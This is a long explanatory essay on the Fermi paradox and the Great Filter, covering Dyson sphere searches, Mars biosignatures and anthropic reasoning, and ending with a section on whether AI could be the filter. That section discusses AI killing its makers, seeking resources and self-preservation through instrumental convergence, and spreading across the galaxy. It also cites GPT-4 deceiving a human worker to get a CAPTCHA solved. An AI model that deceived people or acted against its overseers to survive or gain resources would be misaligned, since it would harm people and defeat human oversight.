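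That still leaves room for a lot of them. If the observable universe has 100 billion galaxies, 2.6% is 2.6 billion. Larger surveys have set limits too, but with more gaps. In 2016, Brian Lacki looked for galaxies hidden entirely behind very cold screens and found none among about three million, but his search didn't test for galaxies that are only partly covered. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) used about 20,000 galaxies and set a cap of 1.7 to 2.9% of the starlight of a galaxy like ours. Curtis and her co-authors object that it left out every galaxy with the infrared colours of a starburst or an active black hole, where waste heat would be hardest to tell from warm dust.

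Searches for Dyson spheres around single stars have produced candidates. The best known come from Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, which in 2024 picked seven out of about five million stars. All seven are red dwarfs that seem to give off more infrared light than expected, and a dusty young disc could not easily explain the excess.

There is now at least marginal evidence that background objects contaminate the signals of most of the candidates. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) found radio sources close to three of them, labelled A, B and G. Sharper images showed that the source near G is a distant galaxy with an active black hole. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) then examined old images of the other six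 and of three newer candidates. It found significant contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, marginal evidence for H and J, and no obvious sign for D, E, F and I.

Two of those four were ruled out within the month. In July, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) reported in *Project Hephaistos* that they had observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope and found a separate galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. The galaxies produce the extra infrared light. A Dyson sphere of the proposed kind would lie so close to its star that even this telescope couldn't separate the two.

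The original team had expected such coincidences to be rare because it applied the odds of a chance alignment only to the 200,000 stars that its survey had detected at the longer infrared wavelengths. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that a background galaxy might be the reason a star was detected at those wavelengths. Applied to all five million stars, the same odds give about 60 alignments instead of two or three, although other checks would have removed many of them. Some coincidences should be expected among the seven strangest stars out of five million. The team now thinks that dusty galaxies could account for all seven, although no specific source has been identified for candidates F and I.

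### Objects in the solar system

Telescopes can detect only civilisations whose light or radio waves are reaching us now, but objects can outlast the civilisations that made them. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, imagines that one technological civilisation arises in the galaxy each year and lasts 1,000 years. About 1,000 would exist today, or one for every hundred million stars, and our searches could easily have missed them all. But about ten billion would have existed over the galaxy's history, and if even a few of those had sent probes here, something might remain.

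So far, almost nobody has searched the solar system for alien artefacts. Vidal and colleagues list the resolution at which spacecraft have mapped each body. Images of the Moon show details half a metre across, enough to pick out the Apollo landers, but nobody has systematically searched them for artefacts. The global map of Mars shows features down to about 100 metres across, and that of Venus down to about a kilometre. For the moons of Uranus the limit is around 10 kilometres, so a small city there could go unnoticed. Earth is no easier to search, because erosion and plate movement would probably have destroyed any artefact more than about four million years old.

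Crawford also suggests looking in lunar soil for specks of unusual alloys, since any civilisation that mined asteroids would shed debris, and starlight would push the smallest pieces into interstellar space. Such dust could reveal civilisations that never came near us or were trying to hide.

There is one firm result. Nobody took over Earth during the past few billion years, because if they had, we wouldn't be here.

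### What life on Mars would mean

In July 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover drilled into Cheyava Falls, a rock in a dry river valley on Mars. The rock has small pale spots with dark rims. Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that the spots seem to contain two iron minerals, vivianite and greigite, in mudstone that also holds organic carbon. Microbes on Earth often produce these minerals when they feed on organic matter. Chemistry without life can also produce them, though usually in hotter or more acidic conditions than the rock appears to have experienced.

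NASA calls this a potential biosignature, which means it might come from life but needs more study. The rover's instruments can't determine whether it does, and the drilled core is still on Mars. In January 2026 the US Congress declined to fund the existing plan for bringing Perseverance's samples to Earth.

If the spots turn out to be the work of microbes, Bostrom's rule would apply, and a later filter would become more likely. Suppose we initially consider the filter equally likely to be the origin of life, the origin of complex cells, the rise of intelligence, or something in our future. Independent life on Mars would rule out the first, raising the probability of a filter in our future from a quarter to a third. Fossils of a Martian animal would rule out the first two and raise it to a half. Microbes would therefore be bad news, but the increase would be modest, and it would be smaller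 still if the filter consists of several hard steps, since ruling out one would leave the others.

The rule also requires the two origins to be independent. Impacts have thrown rocks from Mars to Earth, where collectors have found hundreds of them. Microbes may have travelled between the planets in the same way, in either direction. If Martian life used our genetic code, it would probably be related to life on Earth, and the two planets would count as one origin.

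Telescopes may eventually provide a larger sample. Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculate that if a space telescope examined 60 potentially habitable planets and found no signs of life, we could be 95% confident that at most about 5% of such planets have life. That would ease worries about a late filter. If all 60 had life but none showed signs of technology, the filter would probably lie close to us, either in our recent evolutionary past or in our future. The best news would be finding obvious, energy-intensive technology on many planets, because their inhabitants would have survived the stage that comes next for us.

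### Why one history says so little

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, turn the silence into a limit on how long civilisations last. Suppose the galaxy has a million Earth-like planets, each habitable for about five billion years, and a share *f* of them produces one technological civilisation that lasts *L* years. The number that exist at any one time is:

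1,000,000 × *f* × *L* / 5,000,000,000

If every such planet produces a civilisation, *f* is 1, and the number stays at one or below only if *L* is at most 5,000 years. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this is an upper bound under optimistic assumptions, not a prediction. The bound also assumes that we would have noticed other civilisations, which Margot's and Croft's figures make doubtful. It depends most on *f*. If only one planet in a thousand produces a civilisation, the limit rises to five million years, and if only one in a million does, the silence sets no useful limit.

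Rahvar and Rouhani get *f* = 1 partly by treating Earth as typical. Our existence doesn't show that it is, because of the observer selection effect Bostrom described.

The same problem makes it hard to measure technological convergence from a single history. Let *p* be the share of civilisations that discover some technology, and suppose we start by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If we then picked one civilisation at random and found that it had the technology, our average estimate of *p* would rise from 1/2 to 2/3. The probability that *p* is above 99.9%, roughly the level a full filter needs, would rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%, since a single case can at most double it.

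For some technologies, we aren't even a random case. Only a civilisation with radio telescopes can ask why the radio sky is quiet. Every civilisation that asks will therefore have invented radio, whether one in ten invents it or all of them do, so we can't infer anything about *p* from having it ourselves. Deadly technologies pose a further problem, because a civilisation that one of them wiped out can't study its own history.

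### Two ways of counting observers

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for such effects, and the answer makes a large difference to our prospects. Consider two hypotheses that seem equally likely before we take our own existence into account:

- **Early filter:** one civilisation reaches our stage, and it survives and spreads.
- **Late filter:** 1,000 civilisations reach our stage, and all of them die out before they spread.

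Civilisations at our stage are too faint to see from far away, so anyone in our position would see an empty sky under either hypothesis. The silence is therefore not evidence for one over the other.

Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random member of some group of observers who actually exist, called the reference class. If that class contains only people at our stage, every member sees what we see under both hypotheses, so the odds stay even.

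The answer changes if the class is widened to include everyone who will ever live. Suppose the surviving civilisation will have 1,000 times as many people after it spreads as before. Only about one person in 1,000 lives as early as we do if the filter is early, but everybody does if it is late. Finding ourselves at this stage is then about 1,000 times more likely if the filter is late. This is a version of the doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed in the 1980s.

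Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, so we should weight each hypothesis by how many civilisations are in our position. That number is one under the early filter and 1,000 under the late filter.

| Way of reasoning | Odds, early to late | Probability of a late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling, among people at our stage | 1 to 1 | 50% |
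| Self-sampling, among everyone who ever lives | 1 to about 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Self-indication | 1 to 1,000 | 99.9% |

The self-indication assumption amounts to treating Earth as an ordinary planet that could have failed to produce a civilisation. Any given planet is 1,000 times more likely to produce one in the late-filter case, so the fact that ours did is evidence for that case. Bostrom's claim that our existence fits rare and common intelligence equally well therefore holds only if we reject this assumption.

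### Grace's argument and the case against it

People who dislike the doomsday argument often turn to the self-indication assumption, because it cancels the argument's pessimism. The assumption gives more weight to futures with many descendants, because they contain more observers, and this exactly offsets the small chance of being born so early. In *SIA doomsday*, Grace (2010) noticed that the same assumption restores the pessimism for a different reason. She compared three possible worlds, each with the filter in a different place. Worlds in which it comes late have more civilisations at our stage, so we are more likely to be in one of them.

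The argument is valid if one accepts the assumption, but the assumption has odd consequences. Bostrom imagines physicists who have narrowed the truth down to two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them when a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, since the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Most people find this absurd, and Grace's conclusion depends on the same inference. Defenders reply that every known alternative has consequences at least as strange. Self-sampling, for example, gave two different answers in the table depending on the reference class, and nobody knows how to choose the right one.

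An infinite universe would pose another difficulty. Both hypotheses would then imply infinitely many civilisations at our stage, so counting them would no longer favour either. Supporters can compare the density of civilisations instead, but they would need to justify that extra rule.

The starting odds, which were even in the example, also matter. Someone who starts with odds of a million to one against any danger killing all 1,000 civilisations would end up giving the late filter a probability of only about one in 1,000. Such low starting odds can offset a factor of 1,000 but not a much bigger one. With 10¹⁶ civilisations at our stage, as in Hanson's illustration, the factor would outweigh almost any initial doubt, which is the presumptuous philosopher problem again.

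Finally, the sky could be silent despite many civilisations, even without a late filter. They might all choose to stay at home, or they might all be young. Haqq-Misra and colleagues mention the hypothesis that physical conditions in the galaxy have only recently allowed advanced civilisations to develop. Thousands could then be at about our stage now, with no particular catastrophe ahead of them. Self-indication favours that hypothesis just as strongly as a late filter that leaves the same number at our stage.

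### Do we need a late filter at all?

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord question the assumption behind all these arguments, that the silent sky is surprising. They examine the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake wrote in 1961 to estimate how many detectable civilisations the galaxy contains. It multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the lifetime of a civilisation. People usually put in one best guess for each factor and get a single number. If that number is large, the silence looks like a paradox.

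"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a simple example to show how multiplying best guesses can mislead. Suppose nine factors decide whether a star produces a civilisation, and all we know about each is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so one star in a billion should produce a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 civilisations, and the chance of its having none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. A few low values can make the product very small, while the average stays at 100 because some draws give thousands of civilisations.

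The real uncertainties are far larger. Nobody knows how often life starts on a suitable planet, and Sandberg, Drexler and Ord let the rate vary over dozens of orders of magnitude. They put the probability that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%, depending on how they account for our failure to find anyone.

On these figures, an empty sky is roughly what we should have expected, so a late filter has little left to explain. The silence should still change our beliefs a bit, mostly about the factors we know least. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" lets the lifetime of a civilisation range from about a hundred years to ten billion. That is only eight powers of ten, and the uncertainty about the origin of life is many times wider. Most of the update therefore applies to biological steps we have already passed. The paper concludes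 that the silence gives no good reason for pessimism about human survival.

Two things could weaken this conclusion. A second, independent origin of life would rule out most of the very low values for the factor that most affects the result, so a discovery on Mars would weaken the argument more than the simple calculation with four possible filters suggests. The paper's calculation also treats our own existence as no evidence that life is common. Someone who accepts self-indication would give extra weight to the crowded galaxies, and Grace's argument would apply again. Most of the disagreement with Grace comes from that one assumption.

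### Loud civilisations and quiet ones

Hanson has since changed his account of the silence. In 2021 he, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson published a model in which fast-expanding civilisations already exist, but too far away for us to see. They call these civilisations "loud" or "grabby", and the rest "quiet". Moore (2022) explains how the model works in a review with the same title as their paper, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*.

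The model starts from the puzzle of why we appeared so early. In the hard-steps model, a planet's chance of producing intelligence is proportional to the time available raised to the power of the number of steps. Some planets around small, long-lived stars might stay habitable ten times as long as Earth. With six steps, such a planet is a million times more likely to complete them by the end of its habitable life than in the first tenth of it. Most civilisations should therefore appear long after now.

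The proposed explanation for our early appearance is that loud civilisations fill the universe and stop new ones from arising in the space they take. Any civilisation that evolves naturally must therefore do so before they arrive. In a typical run of the model, loud civilisations already occupy 40 to 50% of the universe. We would meet one in about 200 million years, when it would control roughly a million galaxies.

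We don't see expanding civilizations because they travel nearly as fast as their own light. If one starts a billion light years away and expands at 90% of the speed of light, its first light reaches us after a billion years, and its settlers arrive only 110 million years later. At half the speed of light, the gap would be a billion years, and we would probably have noticed somebody by now. Very few observers live during a short gap, so most see an empty sky.

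This makes the total filter smaller than Hanson's original one, though still huge. One loud civilisation for every million galaxies is about one for every 10¹⁷ stars, whereas his first argument required fewer than one in 10²². The model doesn't determine how much of the filter lies ahead of us. Nearly all of it is behind us if most civilisations at our stage become loud, but a large part is still to come if hardly any do.

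Suppose quiet civilisations last a million years on average. For even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy, fewer than one in 10,000 quiet civilisations could become loud. For another to be active in the galaxy today, the figure would have to be below one in ten million. If more of them became loud, loud civilisations would be so common that we would see them, or they would already be here.

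The model has weak points. Our date is surprising only if planets can stay habitable for far longer than Earth, and if we can treat that date as a random draw from the dates of all civilisations. The second condition is self-sampling again, and Lineweaver would presumably object to it because he denied that there is any such group to draw from. Moore also finds some of the model's assumptions questionable.

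But if the model is roughly right, a radio signal from another civilisation in our galaxy would be alarming, even if the message was friendly. It would imply that civilisations like ours have less than one chance in ten million of ever spreading, because they either die out or stay where they are. Finding alien bacteria would be much less worrying, since a galaxy in which intelligence takes six hard steps should have plenty of planets where only the first one or two have happened.

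## Could artificial intelligence be the great filter?

Artificial intelligence meets the universality condition better than most dangerous technologies, but it is less likely to meet the invisibility condition. A machine able to destroy its makers might also be able to carry on without them and travel to another star, whereas a nuclear war or a virus would leave nothing behind that could do so.

### Would other civilisations build it?

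Computation helps with almost any goal. Anyone who wants to build bridges, predict tides or breed crops has to calculate, and a machine that calculates faster is worth having.

Computation also doesn't depend on any particular material. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given the right instructions and enough time and memory. Engineers have since built computers from telephone relays, glass valves and silicon chips, and simple logic circuits from jets of air. A civilisation without silicon could still build computers, although slow hardware might keep it from developing AI.

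The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio give another reason to expect AI elsewhere, in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* (2024). Chemistry and metabolism limit the size and power of organic brains, and they think ours may already be close to the limit. Electronic computers don't have those limits. If Rees and Livio are right, any species that wants much more thinking than its brains can supply will have to build machines to do it. That is a reason to build AI, but it doesn't show that every species would succeed.

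Many companies in several countries have developed advanced AI, but this isn't strong evidence of convergence because they built on the same work. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, in 2017, and developers in the United States, China and France adopted it. Their models therefore count as one discovery. The Soviet Union came closer to an independent test. Its engineers designed their own computers in the 1950s, but in the late 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's System/360. Even the early Soviet machines relied on mathematics and electronics that Western engineers also knew.

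The danger may also come from how an AI is built rather than from what it can do. Today's developers train AI on huge amounts of human writing and other data instead of writing out rules for it to follow, so nobody specifies exactly what it ends up pursuing. A species that kept few written records, or that worked out how to program intelligence by hand, might build AI with quite different risks.

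For AI to be the great filter, nearly every civilisation must develop it before spreading. Probes sent to other stars must be able to act without supervision, so AI is more closely tied to interstellar expansion than engineered viruses are. But a species might settle the other planets around its own star with computers no better than those of the Apollo programme.

### Garrett's argument

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that AI nearly always comes first. The argument has five steps:

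1. Other technological civilisations arise in the Milky Way.
2. They develop AI early in their technological history, and superintelligence soon after.
3. AI advances much faster than spaceflight, so superintelligence arrives before a civilisation can live permanently on several planets.
4. AI then destroys the civilisation.
5. Technological civilisations therefore last only about 100 to 200 years.

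Garrett, a radio astronomer, assumes the first two steps. The third has the most support. Improving AI is largely a problem of data and computing power, whereas spaceflight is limited by energy and materials in a very hostile environment. Those obstacles exist everywhere. But the only evidence of how fast the two technologies advance comes from Earth, where people walked on the Moon half a century before AI could write a decent essay. A species with weaker gravity and a habitable planet next door might have settled that planet before its AI reached the same level.

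For the fourth step, Garrett describes two ways a civilisation could die. Rival groups might let fairly weak AI make military decisions, and its speed might turn a small conflict into a nuclear war. Or a superintelligence might decide that its makers use too much energy and space, and release a deadly virus. Both are possible, but Garrett doesn't estimate how often either would happen, and AI could be the great filter only if one or the other destroyed nearly every civilisation that developed it.

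The lifetime in the fifth step follows from assuming that disaster strikes before settlement and guessing that settlement takes a century or two.

Garrett then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation. The astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1 a year, and he takes an optimistic 0.1 for all the biological and technological ones together. If *L* is the lifetime of a civilisation in years, the number in the galaxy at any one time is:

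*N* = 0.01 × *L*

The failure of radio searches to find any civilisations fits a lifetime of 100 to 200 years, which gives one or two civilisations, but it fits much longer lifetimes just as well. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years, there would be 100 of them, or about one for every billion stars. Margot's search could rule out only densities above about six transmitters per 100,000 stars, and only if the transmitters were extremely powerful.

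Garrett's figures also make it harder for AI to be the great filter. They imply that a new civilisation appears every 100 years, or 50 million over five billion years. If one survivor would have been enough to fill the galaxy, AI must have stopped all 50 million. Garrett notes that biologists prefer values many orders of magnitude lower for the biological factors. With those values, there might have been no other civilisations for AI to destroy.

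Garrett expects a species living on several planets to be much safer, because if AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from the disaster. A reader of the space blog Centauri Dreams objected that superintelligent machines would reach a new colony before the settlers did, because they can withstand much higher accelerations. That would make AI more lethal, but the AI would already be travelling through space.

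Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, reaches a similar conclusion by treating AI as a second intelligent species and recalling the Neanderthals' fate after they met modern humans. Bailey borrows two ideas from Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very intelligent machine needn't be kind. Instrumental convergence implies that an AI with almost any goal would try to preserve itself and gain resources, which might bring it into conflict with people. As an early warning, Bailey cites a safety test in which the language model GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots.

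### Where are the machines?

Instrumental convergence makes AI look dangerous, but it also makes AI a poor candidate for the great filter. An AI that wanted more energy and materials would have little reason to stop at one planet, since most of the energy and materials it could use are elsewhere.

Hanson dismissed the idea in a parenthesis about a future catastrophe: "this disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". Gregory Lewis developed the remark into a full argument in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI"). Lewis counts an expanding AI as life that has got through the filter. If AI had destroyed its makers on many planets, we should see the machines spreading, or they should have reached Earth and prevented us from existing.

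Armstrong also calls AI "certainly not a great filter" in *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*. When Hanson listed possible late filters on Overcoming Bias in 2010, he left out powerful AI for this reason, crediting the point to Grace. His list included engineered pandemics, nuclear war, sudden extreme climate change and a totalitarian government that ends growth.

Garrett says that machines would be especially well suited to exploring space and could spread throughout the galaxy. He treats the lack of any sign of them as further evidence of a filter. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) points out that if AI destroyed its makers, the machines' absence needs an explanation too. Bailey suggests that alien AI might be moving through space and killing any biological species that reveals itself. In that case the filter would be a machine civilisation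 that had spread, although a filter is supposed to prevent civilisations from spreading.

Some AIs might have goals that they could achieve without leaving their home star system. A commenter on Lewis's post imagined an AI with orders to keep everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It might put everyone into a state of permanent pleasure, blow up the Sun to finish early, and shut itself down. Another commenter replied that an AI trying to make success as certain as possible would also send out probes, in case the Sun had somehow survived or aliens tried to restore it.

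That answer assumes an AI that is never satisfied with being fairly sure, and other AIs might well stop at that point. But if AI destroyed 50 million civilisations and only one in a million of the resulting machines expanded, 50 would still have set out across our galaxy.

Expanding machines might also travel so fast that nobody sees them coming. At 99.9% of the speed of light, they could cross the galaxy and arrive only about 100 years after the light from their departure. This could explain why we don't see them on their way, but not why they haven't arrived. If AIs had often appeared in our galaxy, one would probably have reached Earth long before humans evolved. The explanation works better if the machines start extremely far away, as in Hanson's model of loud civilisations. But then civilisations that produce them must be rare, which requires a large early filter.

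### The filter is early, or AI is hard

Armstrong's August 2014 post *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* turns the visibility objection into a dilemma. Because an AI could easily spread, the filter must act before anyone builds one. If AI is easy to build, we may already have built it or be about to, which leaves almost no time for anything else to stop us, so the filter must be behind us. If AI is hard to build, civilisations could spend a long time trying, and some other disaster could destroy them before they succeed.

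The second possibility has become much less plausible since 2014. AI systems now solve famous open problems in mathematics and do a growing share of the research on their successors. A danger that destroys 1% of the remaining civilisations each year would stop nearly all of them if they needed 1,000 years to build AI, but 82% would survive to build it if they needed only 20. The danger would have to destroy half of the remaining civilisations every year to leave only one in a million after 20 years.

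But the AI in Armstrong's dilemma has to be able to colonise the universe, and today's systems can't, because they depend on mines, chip factories and power stations that people run. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev says a civilisation has this ability when its machines can mine, build, repair and extend themselves beyond their home planet with little help, and can launch probes to other stars. He estimates very roughly that humanity is 50 to 200 years from reaching this stage. He treats companies' announced plans for computing satellites and lunar factories as ambitions, not forecasts.

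To leave one civilisation in a million after 200 years, a danger would have to destroy about 7% of those remaining each year. That rate is easier to believe than half each year, but it is far above most estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war. Progress in AI has therefore made an early filter more likely, but has not quite ruled out a late one.

One reader of Armstrong's post suggested that something might instead destroy civilisations just before they develop AI, but thought this a little unlikely because civilisations may develop technologies in different orders. This explanation requires nearly all of them to acquire the deadly technology just before superintelligence. Weapons controlled by weaker AI would be a natural candidate for that technology.

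### AI that dies with its makers

A nuclear war started by weak AI, the first of Garrett's two scenarios, avoids the visibility objection because it leaves no machines capable of spreading. But the filter would then be the weapon, and AI would be one reason for its use. AI could make nuclear war more frequent without making any one war more deadly, and a war would still have to kill everyone or end technology for good to act as a filter. Similarly, if AI helped a small group to design a virus, the virus would still have to be capable of killing a whole species.

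A superintelligence might also destroy itself along with its makers. Rival AIs could wipe one another out. Or, since designing a virus may be much easier than running an economy, an AI could kill its makers before it had learned to run the power stations it depends on. But an AI that can plan ahead would have good reason to wait until it could look after itself. Self-destruction could be the filter only if nearly every AI became able to kill its makers before it could replace them, and then acted too soon.

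Dougan expects machines to fail for a different reason. He argues that they will never become conscious, so they will remain tools and stop working once their makers die out. But a machine needs to be able to repair and copy itself to spread, and it doesn't need to be conscious, any more than a virus does. Dougan also suggests that the silence supports his view, because conscious machines would have colonised the universe by now, but that follows only if many civilisations have had time to build them.

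### Machines that stay at home

Rees and Livio accept that machines will probably replace or overtake their makers, perhaps within a century or two in our case, and could last for billions of years. They deny that this makes the silence much more puzzling. Natural selection favoured organisms that were good at surviving and competing, but it wouldn't shape machines that design their own successors. Such machines might have no urge to expand, and could live "quiet, contemplative lives".

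Their proposal is more plausible if the machines take over peacefully. It would be strange for an AI to exterminate its makers for their resources and then leave the rest of the galaxy alone.

Natural selection could also return once the machines spread to different stars. Messages between stars would take too long for any central authority to keep all the machines up to date, so it would be hard to keep them identical. They would also have to adapt to whatever materials and energy they found. Over time they would diverge, and those that copied themselves most would become the most common.

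Error-correcting codes, which Ellery proposed for probes, could prevent accidental changes but not changes that the machines made on purpose. A more serious limit is that selection can't explain the first departure of either machines or settlers. Rees and Livio could be right about many machines that stay around one star, but their argument explains the silence only if it holds for nearly all machines for billions of years.

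The astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant in May 2026 that civilisations become too complicated for their members to manage, so they hand more of their major decisions to AI. As Ivliev summarises the article, a rational AI would have little reason to expand across the galaxy if the main motives were prestige and romance. In this account, civilisations can lose interest in expanding without dying out.

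Ivliev agrees that AI might reject starships full of heroic settlers, but argues that what is rational depends on what the AI values. If it values survival or knowledge, it should want a backup somewhere else. Let *p* be the chance per billion years of a disaster that destroys a civilisation with no backup, *V* the value it places on its survival, and *c* the cost of sending backups. It should send them if:

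*pV* > *c*

Sending probes could take very little energy. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, roughly what humanity uses in two seconds. Launching it would take more than that, but at one probe a year, a civilisation could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years in 10,000 years. If the civilisation values its survival only as much as its whole energy budget, the chance of disaster is 1%, and the probes use a billionth of the budget, the expected benefit is ten million times the value of the energy used.

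This calculation leaves out the danger from the backups themselves. An AI that expected its distant copies to change might worry that they would return as rivals. If *q* is the chance that they cause a disaster, the condition becomes:

(*p* − *q*)*V* > *c*

An AI that thinks *q* is larger than *p* should not send probes, however few resources they take and however much it values survival. Ivliev replies that a careful civilisation would strictly limit copying or send probes that can't copy themselves. His argument also requires only a few civilisations to send probes, whereas Popov's explanation requires almost all of them to refuse.

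### Machines that spread quietly

Ivliev places the filter just before machines can run industry in space by themselves. He thinks few or no civilisations have got that far in our part of the galaxy, perhaps because it is so hard to control AI, govern powerful technology and sustain industry away from home all at once. AI is therefore part of his filter, but it does not necessarily destroy civilisations. Any civilisation that did get through would spread, but with small, sparse machines that use little energy and spend long periods dormant. If each successful probe led to two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

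If the machines would be very hard to notice, our failure to notice them is poor evidence that they don't exist. Ivliev considers the possibility that they are here undetected, but finds it simpler to suppose that none ever came. That explanation would be more convincing if somebody had searched the Moon and the asteroids for them.

Quiet machines would, however, weaken the visibility objection, because AI could have destroyed its makers on many planets and spread across the galaxy without our knowing. But the AIs most likely to kill their makers are also the least likely to be quiet. A machine that exterminated a species for using too much energy and space, as Garrett imagines, would be unlikely to waste nearly all the light of every star it reached.

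*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) also predicts that machines should be everywhere. It simulates the Drake equation many times, and in most runs AI comes to dominate the Milky Way, spreading orders of magnitude faster than the species that built it. The paper suggests that we have found no sign of these machines because they have no interest in us, seeing us as neither a threat nor a resource. This might explain why nobody has contacted us, but not why the stars show no signs of engineering, since machines could ignore us and still build around stars.

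AI could also hide civilisations from us simply by speeding up their progress. *SETI's blind spot* (2026) supposes that technology grows at a constant rate *α*, from the lowest level we could detect, *K*ₘᵢₙ, to the highest, *K*ₘₐₓ, after which it no longer produces the signals we look for. The detectable period lasts:

ln(*K*ₘₐₓ / *K*ₘᵢₙ) / *α*

If AI makes technology double every five years, *α* is about 0.14 a year and the detectable period lasts about 100 years. These figures imply that the highest detectable level of technology is about a million times the lowest. Better telescopes that made this range ten times wider would add only about 16 years. For machine civilisations whose technology doubles every eight months or faster (*α* of 1 a year or more), the period falls below 20 years.

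These figures give a similar result to Garrett's lifetimes of 100 to 200 years, but without requiring civilizations to die out. They better explain why we have missed radio signals than why we see no settlers. Machines that collected much of a star's light would give off heat however advanced they were.

### Three claims about AI

People who argue about AI and the great filter often move between three different claims:

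1. AI may destroy humanity.
2. AI destroys nearly every civilisation that builds it.
3. AI explains the Great Silence.

The visibility objection applies to the third claim and does little to weaken the first. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* gives an example in which a planet has a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, and an intelligent species then has a one in ten chance of surviving the development of AI. Nine out of ten such species would die, but AI would not explain the silence, because almost no intelligent species would have existed in the first place. The second claim could also be true without AI explaining the silence. If the machines expanded each time, AI would change who was in the visible civilisations without reducing their number.

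Lewis thinks the silence should make us worry somewhat less about AI, but how much less depends on how common we think civilisations are. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that civilisations are common rather than rare and, independently, a 50% probability that AI nearly always destroys its makers and expands, rather than never doing so. Suppose also that if AI is harmless, something else that doesn't expand could have stopped all the civilisations. Of the four combinations, the silence then rules out only common civilisations with destructive AI, so the probability of destructive AI falls from 50% to 33%. If we had started with an 80% probability that civilisations are rare, it would fall only to 44%.

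The self-indication assumption (SIA) would make an expanding AI much less likely still. In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace points out that if such an AI lies ahead of us, we must be about the first civilisation in our part of the universe to reach this stage. SIA favours hypotheses in which many civilisations are in our position, so it counts heavily against an expanding AI. Grace notes that it also counts against humanity spreading peacefully through space. Someone who accepts this reasoning should expect something else to stop us before either can happen. The reasoning does not make it less likely that an AI will destroy us without expanding, since that could happen to any number of civilisations without leaving a trace.

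The difference between the claims also affects what we should do. Garrett calls for strict global regulation of AI, and Bailey for a moratorium on some kinds of research. If they are right that AI is the filter, Shulman's argument implies that such precautions would probably fail for us, as they did for almost every other civilization. If they are wrong, the silence is no evidence that other civilizations have tried such precautions.
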